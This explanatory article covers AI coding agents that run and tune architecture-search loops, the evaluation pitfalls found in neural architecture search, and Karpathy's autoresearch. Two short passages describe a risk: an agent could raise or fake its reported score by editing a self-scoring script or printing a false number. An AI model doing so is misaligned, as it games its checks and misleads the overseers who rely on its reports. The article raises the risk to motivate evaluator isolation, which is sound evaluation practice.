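# AI coding agents that run and tune their own architecture search loops, and how their results are evaluated

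## What these loops are and how they work

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and acts on the output without a person approving each step. The agent can run a search loop if it has a program to improve, a way to score it and permission to keep trying. It proposes a change, tests the changed program, keeps the change if the score improves and discards it otherwise, then repeats. The program may train a language model, describe the circuits of a processor, or carry out a single demanding calculation on a graphics chip. If each test takes five minutes, a loop can test about a hundred changes overnight.

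Automated search is much older than language models. Researchers have long used optimisation algorithms to choose the numerical settings of their models. By the late 1980s some were also using evolutionary methods to search over the structure of neural networks, an approach that became popular in the 2010s as neural architecture search. Coding agents are a new source of proposals for these searches. A better score is still easy to get and hard to interpret, because luck, a faulty test or simply retuning a few settings can produce one.

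### The parts of a loop

Every loop has five parts. The search space is the set of candidates the loop can propose, and the proposer picks the next one. The evaluator is the code that tests the candidate, including any checks for correctness, and returns its score. The keep rule determines whether the candidate replaces the champion, the best-scoring candidate so far. The budget limits the number of tests and how long each may run. Papers label these parts differently. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as a training pipeline, a proposer, an executor and an acceptance rule, while *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) uses a proposer, a runner and an orchestrator that decides when to stop.

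In an invented example, a script trains a small network to recognise handwritten digits. The agent may edit anything in the script and gets 200 training runs of two minutes each. A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, counts the network's mistakes on 10,000 digits not used in training. The original script produces a network that makes 310 mistakes. An edited script replaces the current best one only if its network makes at least 10 fewer mistakes.

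In round one, the agent reads the script and adds a third layer to the two-layer network. The new version makes 280 mistakes and becomes the champion. In round two, the agent raises the three-layer script's learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network. This version makes 276 mistakes, but four fewer is too small an improvement to replace the champion. The loop restores the old learning rate, logs the attempt and starts round three from the version that made 280 mistakes.

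A loop may discard a version that scored slightly better because the same script rarely scores the same twice. Training begins from random numbers, and a different random seed might change the number of mistakes by several in either direction, which is called seed noise. With no required margin of improvement, the loop would keep versions that were only lucky, while too wide a margin would make it reject small gains that were real. *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026) describes a loop that rewrites an algorithm for moving the atoms of a molecule into a stable arrangement. A candidate must lower the relative cost per molecule by more than 0.0001, and an error on a single molecule disqualifies it.

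The evaluator has to be outside the agent's control, because an agent could edit a script that reports its own score to make it report a higher one. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), all scores come from outside the files that the agents may edit. In one task, which rewards training an image classifier quickly, the evaluator times each run and rejects any that falls below a set accuracy.

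The budget determines what a loop can search. Fortune (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose program autoresearch made this kind of loop popular, as saying that agents can work on any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate or has a more efficient substitute. A proxy run is a short or small test that stands in for the full-sized run, such as five minutes of training on a small model instead of months on a large one. Using proxy runs allows many more rounds, but it relies on the assumption that what helps the small model also helps the large one.

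### Architecture and hyperparameters

The transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models. It passes text through a stack of similar layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text use information from the positions before it.

Architecture means the structure of a model (or of a processor), as opposed to its numerical settings. In a transformer, for example, the architecture determines whether a layer's attention reaches back over the whole text or only over a short stretch. A hyperparameter is a value set before training begins, such as the learning rate. In the invented case above, the agent changed the architecture in round one and a hyperparameter in round two.

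Real training scripts mix architecture choices with other settings. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, automatically extracted 14 adjustable settings from the training script of autoresearch by collecting every top-level constant with a name in capitals. The settings include the number of layers, from 4 to 24, and a choice among six attention patterns. They also include four learning rates and two batch sizes (how much text the model processes at a time). An optimiser handles all 14 as entries in one list, whether or not a researcher would call them architecture.

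Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, explicitly separates architecture choices from other training choices for a system that detects collisions in dashcam video. Six networks for reading the frames, five for combining them over time and four ways of pooling the result give 120 architectures. Three loss functions and 300 combinations of training settings bring the total to 108,000 discrete configurations, not counting the learning rate. That is too many to try them all, so the method of choosing the next candidate matters.

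### Choosing the next candidate

Random search draws each setting independently from a range fixed in advance. Learning rates and similar quantities are usually drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.01 to 0.02 gets about as many trials as the range from 0.1 to 0.2. Because no trial affects the next, random search is a useful baseline. Run with the same search space and budget as another method, it shows how much of that method's result could have been found without learning from earlier trials.

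Bayesian optimisation uses the earlier trials. It fits a statistical model to them, and for any untested candidate *x* this model gives a probability distribution over the score *y* that *x* might get. An acquisition function then turns the distribution into a single number for how promising *x* is, and the candidate with the highest number goes to the evaluator. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, gives expected improvement as a common choice. Where lower scores are better and *y\** is the score to beat, it is

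$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \int_{-\infty}^{y^*} (y^* - y)\, p(y \mid x)\, dy$$

that is, the average amount by which *x* would beat *y\**, counting failures as zero. A candidate can rate highly because the model predicts a good score for it (exploitation), or because the model is so uncertain there that a very good score remains possible (exploration).

The usual statistical model is a Gaussian process, which predicts scores from settings. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) instead models which settings are likely given a score. It splits the trials by score into a small better group and a large worse group; in one of the original versions, the better group is the top 15 per cent. It fits one probability density, *l(x)*, to the settings in the better group and another, *g(x)*, to the rest. Then it draws some candidates from *l* and tests the one with the highest ratio *l(x)/g(x)*. If learning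 rates near 0.04 are common among the 15 best of 100 trials and rare among the other 85, the next trial will probably use one near 0.04. "Tree-structured" refers to settings that exist only when another setting has a certain value, such as an option for the third layer of a network that may have only two. Watanabe notes that TPE leans towards exploitation, so it tends to search close to settings that have already worked.

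CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, keeps a cloud of candidates in place of a model of the scores. As Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, sets it out, each generation begins with a handful of points from a normal distribution,

$$x_k \sim m + \sigma\, \mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

where *m* is the centre of the cloud, *σ* its overall size and the covariance matrix *C* its shape. After testing them, the algorithm moves *m* to a weighted average of the best points, typically the better half. It stretches *C* along the directions in which the good points lay, and it enlarges *σ* if recent moves kept going the same way or shrinks it if they cancelled out. Suppose a high learning rate pays off only together with a large batch. The cloud then tilts along that diagonal, and later candidates raise both settings together. The method assumes continuous numbers, so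 a choice among named attention patterns fits it poorly.

All these methods use only a list of settings and their scores. A language model used as the proposer can draw on more information. Li names three things that TPE lacks: the error messages of crashed runs, outside knowledge from the model's training, and the record of which idea led to which. An agent with the right tools can also look things up in papers. Ferreira and colleagues observed a language model using outside knowledge in a hybrid that let it overrule CMA-ES. In one trial, CMA-ES suggested long-range attention in every layer and batch sizes of 61 and 133,143. The language model substituted short-range attention, which needs less memory, and batch sizes of 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. It also raised a learning rate. The new configuration got the best score so far, but with so many changes at once,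 it's unclear which of them helped.

The other difference is the search space. A classical optimiser can only combine options listed beforehand, while an agent that edits code can write new mechanisms. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) notes that when an agent adds a mechanism to a training script, the mechanism's settings add dimensions to the search. The agents' ideas can narrow as a loop runs, however. In a study by He and colleagues, which followed loops on four language-model tasks for 500 rounds, the lines that the agents edited stayed as varied as at the start, but the number of distinct kinds of idea fell by 50 to 70 per cent. Small and mid-sized language models also keep poor track of past trials. In tests by Ferreira and colleagues, some kept proposing configurations that ran out of memory after seeing many such failures in the log.

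### Validation bits per byte

Loops that train language models mostly need one number for how good the model is. A common choice is validation bits per byte, or val_bpb. A language model does not read letters. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. The cross-entropy of a token is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, in units named nats, so a token that the model thought unlikely costs a lot. Then

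$$\text{val\_bpb} = \frac{\text{total cross-entropy in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

with both quantities taken over the same held-back text. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. The outcome is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte, and lower is better.

Dividing by bytes allows comparison across tokenisers. Suppose a 1,000-byte text makes 250 tokens, and a model uses an average of 4 bits to encode each one. That is 1,000 bits, or 1.0 bit per byte. A coarser tokeniser splits the same text into 200 tokens, and a second model uses an average of 5 bits for each. The second model looks worse per token, but it also encodes the text in 1,000 bits and so scores the same 1.0 bit per byte. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) points out that perplexity, the older per-token measure, makes sense only with a fixed tokeniser.

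Bits per byte allows comparison between models with different tokenisers, but it does not remove the tokeniser's influence on the score. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, considered untrained models that give every token the same probability, and found that their scores still differ. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and on English web text the product of the two is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Because the tokeniser has already absorbed common letter sequences from data, some models score better before any training. A loop that holds the tokeniser fixed, as autoresearch does, avoids this problem.

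A lower val_bpb does not necessarily mean a more useful model. Schaeffer and Koyejo also compared bits per byte with results on four tests of grammar, mathematics and programming, using 85 versions of one network that other researchers had each trained with a different tokeniser. Even the strongest correlation, −0.30 for mathematics, accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in results. The finding does not transfer directly to a loop that changes only the architecture, because those models differed in their tokenisers and the test scores were noisy.

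### Training, validation and test data

A model can do well on examples it has memorised, so researchers divide their data into training, validation and test sets. They train the model on the first, compare candidates on the second, and leave the third untouched until they have finished choosing. Li splits 1,500 dashcam videos 80/10/10 and keeps each video within one set, so that near-identical frames of the same incident don't appear in both training and test data. For language models, the validation data are text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses 18,523 validation documents from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers.

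Validation scores become less reliable as a search loop runs. No candidate trains on the validation data, but the loop uses them in every round to decide which candidate to keep. After hundreds of rounds, it has chosen its current best candidate partly because that candidate happens to suit those particular examples. Only a held-out test, on data or tasks the loop never used to choose candidates, can show how much of the gain carries over.

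He and colleagues measured the difference with three sets of scores. The keep rule used the in-loop score. Every ten rounds the researchers took an audit score on other data, which in some versions of their system could trigger a return to an earlier champion. They took a blind score once, at the end, and no part of the loop used it. By round 300 the in-loop gains were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the held-out gains, so the in-loop score was a poor guide to what a user of the model would get. Overfitting may not explain all of the gap, because the audit tasks came from different sources by design (a loop tuned on grade-school mathematics was audited on science questions and harder mathematics), and even a sound improvement may shrink on a different task.

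### Three meanings of "self-improvement"

Writers use "self-improvement" for loops that do quite different things. In the simplest case, an agent improves a separate artefact, such as a training script, a chip design or numerical code, and the agent itself does not change. This is true even when the artefact is a language model, because the small model produced by a five-minute training run is not the large model that wrote the training script.

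An agent can also improve its own scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code that turn a language model into an agent. It might rewrite the instructions it receives at the start of each task, or the code that retries a failed command. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this by evolving a population of coding agents that edit their own source code.

A loop can also improve its own search procedure, such as the rules for picking which earlier candidate to build on. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat et al., 2026) describes a system named Hyperagents in which the rules for editing an agent can themselves be edited. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) traces this idea back to programs such as EURISKO, from the early 1980s, which stored its own problem-solving rules in a form that it could modify and test. EURISKO relied heavily on its user to weed out the bad rules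 because it had no evaluator that could.

Most of the systems described below do the first of these, improving an artefact other than themselves. None of the three requires changing the proposing model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Even SIA, which Hebbar and colleagues built to update weights as well as scaffolds, retrains only the model that carries out the task and leaves the weights of the proposing model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, unchanged.

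## Neural architecture search and its evaluation problems, 2016 to 2021

Neural architecture search, with which Karpathy has compared autoresearch, used the same kind of loop as today's coding agents. But small neural networks, evolutionary algorithms or gradient descent proposed the architectures, and they could only combine parts from a list that researchers had written by hand. Researchers in the field reported a series of record results between 2016 and 2018. In 2019, several groups found that architectures picked at random from the same lists came close to many of those results.

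Most of this work used two small tests, and lower scores are better on both. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing, and the score is the percentage of test images that a network gets wrong. Penn Treebank is a small body of English text for language modelling, and its score is perplexity.

### A controller that writes architectures

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, described a network as a sequence of tokens and trained a second network, the controller, to write such sequences. For each layer of an image classifier, the controller chooses the height and width of the filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image), then the number of filters. It draws each choice from a probability distribution and uses the result as an input when making the next choice. It also chooses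 which earlier layers feed into the new one.

The finished description defines a child network. The child trains for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, on 45,000 images, and its accuracy on another 5,000 determines the reward. Zoph and Le took the best accuracy of the last five epochs and cubed it, which stretches the differences between good networks: a rise from 90 to 92 per cent lifts the reward from 0.729 to 0.779. They then adjusted the controller's weights *θ* with a standard reinforcement learning rule. For a batch of *m* children with rewards *R*, the controller's weights move in the direction

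$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_{t-1},\dots,a_1;\theta)\,(R_k - b)$$

where *a<sub>t</sub>* is the *t*-th choice in a description and *b* is a moving average of earlier rewards. If a child beats the average, every choice in its description becomes more probable. If it falls short, every choice becomes less probable. The rule gives all the choices in a description the same credit or blame, so the controller needs a great many children to learn which ones mattered.

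Zoph and Le trained 12,800 child networks, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics chips (GPUs). This took two weeks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023). The search produced a 39-layer network with an error of 4.47 per cent on CIFAR-10. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, and the larger network had an error of 3.65 per cent. DenseNet, a comparable human design, had an error of 3.74 per cent, and a more efficient version of it had 3.46 per cent. They also tuned the learning rate and three other training settings, but only for the best architecture from the search.

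"Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning" included a random-search control on Penn Treebank. The controller's best design beat the best one found by random search, and its top designs were also better on average. Later papers often had weaker controls.

### Evolution with a limited lifespan

The search space for whole network designs is huge. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) narrowed the search to two small blocks, called cells, that repeat many times in a fixed layout. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) kept this search space but replaced the controller with an evolutionary algorithm.

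The algorithm starts by training and scoring 100 random architectures. In each round, it draws 25 architectures from the population at random and takes the most accurate as the parent. It copies the parent with one small random change, either replacing an operation or rerouting an operation's input. It then trains the child for 25 epochs, adds it to the population, and removes the oldest member.

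Evolutionary algorithms of this type usually discard the worst member instead. Real and colleagues suggest that discarding the oldest helps because of seed noise. When only the worst member is discarded, an architecture that scores well through a lucky run can stay in the population and produce many descendants. When members have a limited lifespan, an architecture remains only if its copies also score well when retrained. In an artificial search space where noise was the only difficulty, the version with ageing did better, as this explanation predicts. A loop that compares each candidate with a single stored best score lacks this protection against lucky runs.

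In one of the better-controlled comparisons of the period, Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, using the same code to build, train and score networks. Each run covered 20,000 models and used 450 GPUs for about a week. Evolution was ahead early on, reinforcement learning caught up by the end, and both beat random search. But the differences between searched designs were small. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the evolved network AmoebaNet-A classified 82.8 per cent of images correctly, against 82.7 per cent for NASNet-A, a reinforcement learning design of about the same size. AmoebaNet-A set a record of 83.9 per cent only after the researchers enlarged it to more than five times as many parameters.

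### Weight sharing and differentiable search

Few laboratories could spare 450 GPUs for a week. Most of the computation went into training every candidate network from scratch, only to record one score and discard the weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, which avoids this by treating every candidate as a path through one large network that contains all the options. All candidates that use the same operation at the same position share one set of weights for it.

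ENAS alternates between training the shared weights and training the controller. For one pass through the training data, it samples architectures from the controller and updates the shared weights. It then freezes those weights and trains the controller for about 2,000 steps, using accuracy on small batches of validation images as the reward. At the end, it samples several architectures, scores them with the shared weights and retrains only the best from scratch. The search took less than 16 hours on a single GPU and used over a thousand times less computation than the original method. The design it found for CIFAR-10 had an error of 2.89 per cent.

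Scoring an architecture with shared weights takes little compute, but the score is only a proxy for how the architecture would perform if trained alone, and it can be misleading. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that no architecture can reach its best performance with weights that must also work for all the others. An architecture that needs unusual weights may score poorly during the search even if it would perform best when trained alone.

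Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, dispensed with the controller. Where earlier methods choose one operation for each connection in a cell, DARTS computes all of them and blends the results:

$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\;o(x)$$

Each operation *o* has a number *α<sub>o</sub>* that sets its share of the blend. Because these numbers vary continuously, gradient descent can adjust them like ordinary weights. The algorithm takes a step on the *α* values to reduce the error on validation data, then a step on the network's weights to reduce the error on training data, and repeats. In principle the weights should train to completion before every change to *α*, but DARTS approximates this with a single training step. When the search ends, DARTS keeps the strongest operations, drops the rest and trains the resulting network from scratch.

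DARTS reached an error of 2.76 per cent on CIFAR-10 after a few GPU days (one GPU day is one GPU running for a day). Liu and colleagues reported that earlier searches took 2,000 GPU days with reinforcement learning and 3,150 with evolution. They ran the DARTS search four times with different seeds and kept the cell that did best on validation data. The published spread of ±0.09 comes from training that one cell repeatedly, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between searches.

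### Random search in the same space

Earlier comparisons with random search had sampled few architectures. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) note that ENAS had been compared with a single random architecture, and DARTS with 8 on Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10. They ran two stronger versions of random search in the DARTS search space.

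One version of random search used early stopping. It trained each random architecture for one epoch, trained the best quarter for four times as many, and repeated this until the survivors had trained for up to 300 epochs. It tried over 300 architectures on Penn Treebank in two GPU days and over 700 on CIFAR-10 in nine GPU days. The other version adopted weight sharing. It trained a shared set of weights on randomly drawn architectures, used those weights to score thousands more architectures, and retrained the best.

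| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, published | 56.3 | 2.89 (best result) |
| DARTS, published | 55.7 | 2.76 ± 0.09 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78 ± 0.12 |
| Random search in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29 ± 0.15 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 ± 0.13 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85 ± 0.08 |

Random search with early stopping roughly matched ENAS, and its best seed on CIFAR-10 had an error of 2.85 per cent. DARTS remained ahead of it on both tests, though by much less than the older baseline had suggested. Random search with weight sharing had the best perplexity in the table, but a second run with new seeds scored 56.5. This one-point difference between runs is larger than any difference between the searched designs and the two stronger random searches. On CIFAR-10, six runs gave average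 errors from 2.85 to 3.00 per cent. Li and Talwalkar had also tuned how they trained the shared weights, so their best figures benefited from some selection.

Short training runs were also a poor guide to the results of longer ones. Li and Talwalkar trained the cells from four DARTS searches for 100 epochs and then for 600. The best cell at 100 epochs was the worst at 600. They also examined 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at leading conferences since 2018 and found none exactly reproducible. Some lacked code, and the rest did not supply the random seeds.

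### The training recipe and the search space

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues made a related finding in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2019), which looked at DARTS, ENAS and NAO. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues found that experts had engineered these search spaces so well that any randomly selected architecture did very well, according to *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019). They recommended random search with early stopping, averaged over several seeds, as a baseline.

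Yang and colleagues then measured the contribution of the search itself across eight methods and five image datasets. For each combination they took eight architectures from the method's search and eight drawn at random from the same space, and trained all of them with the method's own recipe. They reported the relative improvement,

$$RI = 100\times\frac{Acc_m - Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

where *Acc<sub>m</sub>* is the average accuracy of the searched architectures and *Acc<sub>r</sub>* that of the random ones. It was negative in 13 of the 40 cases, and only one method, PDARTS, beat the random average on all five datasets. This is a lower bar than random search, which would keep the best of its draws. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain over the average was 0.69 percentage points of accuracy.

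The training recipe made a much bigger difference. Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures from the DARTS space with ten recipes, ranging from a plain one to one with longer training, altered copies of the images and other common additions. The fullest recipe raised accuracy by over three percentage points compared with the plain one, though one of its additions, more channels in each layer, arguably belongs to the architecture. With the fullest recipe, the best of the eight random networks reached 98.15 per cent accuracy, a quarter of a percentage point below the best published result at the time.

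They also trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space with a single recipe. Accuracy ranged only from 96.18 to 97.56 per cent, so seed noise easily changes the order. When they trained 32 architectures twice with different seeds, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.39 at most. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation, so roughly one pair in four swapped places.

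These results apply most directly to searches that use little compute. All eight methods needed less than four GPU days on CIFAR-10, and six were variants of DARTS with shared weights. The results don't overturn the comparison by Real and colleagues, in which two compute-intensive searches beat random search over five repeats each. But they make it hard to attribute a record to a search algorithm if the training recipe or search space was also new.

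### Published changes to the transformer

Hand-designed changes had similar problems. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) reimplemented more than 40 published modifications in one codebase. Their baseline was a 223-million-parameter transformer. They trained each variant on web text with the same hyperparameters, except for a few variants that used a different optimiser, and then tested it on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also trained each variant separately for translation. To measure seed noise, they repeated the first eighth of the web-text training five times for every variant.

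Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Some that helped were small, such as a different activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) or a simpler way of normalising values. Others added parameters or ran more slowly, and several came from the codebase that Narang and colleagues were using. The Evolved Transformer, a product of evolutionary architecture search, was one of the disappointments. It did worse than the baseline on final loss (1.863 against 1.838) and on summarisation (10.76 against 17.78, where higher is better), but it did better on language understanding and used about a tenth less computation.

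Fixed hyperparameters may favour the baseline, because a new architecture may need different settings. Narang and colleagues tested this on one variant, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 configurations. Only two beat the variant's initial result, and the better one reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. They also asked the creators of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. They think a truly useful change should work without much retuning. That standard is demanding, since a change that needs a lower learning rate could still be worth having.

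The pattern has persisted. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 19 newer modifications on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Only two gave improvements distinguishable from seed noise after correcting for the number of tests, and one of those failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds. Validation loss can also hide serious damage. One change to the attention mechanism raised it by just 2.4 per cent but lowered average accuracy on 12 downstream tests by 16 percentage points.

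### Shared tables and a checklist

Careful comparisons needed more compute than many groups had, and one remedy was to train the candidate networks once and share the results. *Neural Architecture Search as Multiobjective Optimization Benchmarks* (2022) defines a tabular benchmark as one that stores the results of every possible candidate in advance. Ying, Klein and colleagues published an early one, NAS-Bench-101, in 2019. It covers every distinct cell with at most seven nodes, nine connections and three types of operation, as *Neural Architecture Performance Prediction Using Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes. These cells produce 423,624 networks. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) reports that the creators trained each network on CIFAR-10 for 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs, three times at each length, producing over five million trained models.

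A search algorithm can then look up a network's score in a table instead of training the network. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) notes that this lets researchers simulate experiments on an ordinary processor with little computation, so they can repeat a search hundreds of times and see how much the result varies. Every algorithm also uses the same search space and training recipe. However, the space is small and rather artificial. *DAS* (2022) points out that the best accuracy in the space is well below that of the leading searched designs, and NAS-Bench-101 does not suit methods that share weights or search by gradient. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, argue that such tables also kept later research within the narrow setting of small image classifiers.

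The other remedy was a checklist for releasing code, comparing methods and reporting details, published in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019). Under the checklist, researchers should release the search code, the code that trains the final networks, and the hyperparameters and seeds. They should compare methods using the same data, search space and training code, and include random search and repeated runs. They should also report how they tuned the search method itself and how much time and resources this took. Yang and colleagues had found no figure for the time spent on such tuning for any of the eight methods they examined.

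### What the searches did achieve

Practitioners adopted some designs found by search. The best-known are probably the EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers that Tan and Le introduced in 2019 and scaled up from a searched network. They became a common choice for image recognition because they were accurate for their size. Another design, AmoebaNet-D, won a Stanford competition for the lowest cost of training on ImageNet, although Real and colleagues had partly designed it by hand, extrapolating from what evolution had produced. Zoph and Le put their language-modelling cell into an existing translation system, and translation quality rose by 0.5 points on the BLEU scale, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. This gain is good evidence for the design itself, because they kept the amount of computation the same and did not retune the system's settings, which had been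 chosen for another cell.

A search space in which almost any choice works is also an achievement, though most of the credit belongs to its designers. Someone who needs a good image classifier can draw one at random from the DARTS space and expect about 97 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Jeong and colleagues, whose system uses a language model to build the space and then a classical algorithm to search it, cite several studies in which the space mattered at least as much as the algorithm. But Yang and colleagues warn that such restricted spaces cannot lead to truly new designs, and they call for spaces that contain bad networks as well as good ones.

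### Three controls

By 2021, researchers had learned to ask for three controls. The first is a random-search baseline with the same search space and budget, and with early stopping if the new method benefits from partial training. Li and Talwalkar suggest reporting how much more computation random search would need to reach the same score, which is more informative than reporting only that the new method scored higher.

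The second is the same training recipe for all candidates, including the baseline. If researchers tune only the winner, as Zoph and Le did, the final score combines the effects of architecture and tuning. Yang and colleagues recommend publishing results both with and without extra training techniques.

The third is to use several random seeds for the search as well as for the final training. Retraining one winning network ten times shows how much that network's results vary, but only repeating the search shows whether the method would find another network as good. Li and Talwalkar note that ten independent runs were already standard in research on hyperparameter optimisation, while papers on architecture search often reported only one.

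## Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy's *autoresearch* replaces the controller or evolutionary algorithm of earlier architecture search with a coding agent. The agent can rewrite any line of a script that trains a small language model, and each test is a five-minute training run. Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, released the repository in March 2026. The release included neither a random-search baseline nor repeated runs of each candidate, so some of its results are much better supported than others.

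### Three files and one cycle

The first file, `prepare.py`, downloads the training text, trains the tokeniser, and contains the evaluation code and fixed constants such as the time limit. Nobody edits it. The agent edits `train.py`, which contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop in about 630 lines. According to vibecodehq, the released script trains an eight-layer transformer with 50.3 million parameters and needs about 45 gigabytes of GPU memory. The human edits `program.md`, a page of plain-English instructions for the agent. Karpathy deliberately kept these basic and expects users to rewrite them over time to get faster progress.

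At the start of a session, the agent opens a new git branch and reads the files. It then runs the unmodified script to get a baseline score.

In each cycle, the agent reads the current code, makes one change to `train.py` and commits it. It then runs the script, which trains a fresh model for five minutes and prints its val_bpb on the validation text. If the score is lower than the current best, the agent keeps the commit and starts the next cycle from it. If the score is higher or the run crashes, the agent reverts to the previous version. It logs every run's score, memory use and a short description of the idea.

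The agent is instructed to loop until someone stops it, but early on not every model did. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026) cites one user's report that GPT-5.4 ignored the instruction, while Claude Opus 4.6 worked for over 12 hours and completed 118 experiments.

### What the constraints buy and cost

Restricting the agent to one file keeps its changes short enough for a person to review, but it also rules out some improvements. The agent cannot install new packages, as techntrek (2026) points out, and it cannot switch to better training data.

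The agent cannot make the test easier because `prepare.py` is locked, but it could still print a false score without touching that file. As charleslow explains, `train.py` itself checks the clock, calls the evaluation function and prints the score, with no elaborate harness around it.

Karpathy gives two reasons for fixing each training run at five minutes. Any two candidates can be compared directly, even if they differ in model size or batch size, and the loop finds the best model that the user's own machine can train in that time. He acknowledges that results from different machines are not comparable. A larger model takes longer per training step, so it completes fewer steps in five minutes. BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* describes a community project in which going from 12 layers to 16 added 84 per cent more parameters,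 cut the number of steps by 23 per cent and made the score worse. The larger model might have scored better on a faster GPU or with an hour of training. Karpathy also advises people with small computers to replace the default attention pattern with plain full-length attention, because the default may run very slowly on their hardware.

Because the runs are short, the loop will also keep a change that speeds up the first five minutes of learning but leaves the model worse after a day of training. It judges each change on a single run, so seed noise can affect which changes it keeps.

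### Overnight results and the seed that did not help

The repository's front page shows a chart of 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, by anwarshamim01, compares the logs of two other sessions, which both started from a val_bpb of 0.9979. One reached 0.9773 in 89 experiments and the other reached 0.9697 in 126.

The longer session lowered val_bpb by 0.028, or 2.8 per cent, but only about 0.008 of that went beyond what the 89-experiment session had reached. The agent in the longer session began by applying four changes from earlier work: a smaller batch, a ninth layer, a different attention pattern and a new position-encoding setting. It then spent most of the night on weight decay, which keeps weights from growing large, and on the weights' initial values.

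The last improvement on the front-page chart was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. A new seed does not improve the method, and the loop kept this one only because a single run happened to get a lower, and so better, score than the previous best. According to a note posted under Karpathy's name after a later session, seed 137 did not help there. Another of the 15 kept changes, a 5 per cent warm-up (a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training), did not reproduce either. The note includes the comment "These things are fragile", which adlrocha also quotes in *Auto-research*.

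The two failures may have different causes. The gain from the seed was pure luck. The gain from the warm-up may have been luck too, but the later session started from a different script, and a warm-up that helps with one batch size may be useless with another. Only repeated runs of the original script, with and without the warm-up, could show whether it helped there. A loop that tests a hundred changes once each will probably keep some by chance. The community project that BestHub describes assigned one agent to run 100 experiments with different seeds, and many of the improvements that other agents had claimed were within the normal variation.

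In June 2026, the company Recursive published *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, which reports record results for the company's automated research system on three benchmarks. One of them, as SuanNi explains in *Recursive AI's First Results*, is the autoresearch task of training a small language model on a single GPU in a fixed time.

### The nanochat leaderboard

Better evidence comes from nanochat, Karpathy's larger project for training a small chat model cheaply. `train.py` is a simplified version of nanochat. nanochat's *Leaderboard* ranks versions of the code by how long a machine with eight H100 GPUs takes to train a model that outscores GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on CORE, a combined measure of 22 tests. GPT-2 scored 0.2565, and OpenAI needed 168 hours and about $43,000 to train it.

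| Entry | Hours | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 3.04 | Starting point, 24 layers |
| Run 2 | 2.91 | Less precise but faster arithmetic |
| Run 3 | 2.76 | Batch size doubled |
| Run 4 | 2.02 | New training dataset |
| Run 5 | 1.80 | Changes from autoresearch |
| Run 6 | 1.65 | Further changes from autoresearch |

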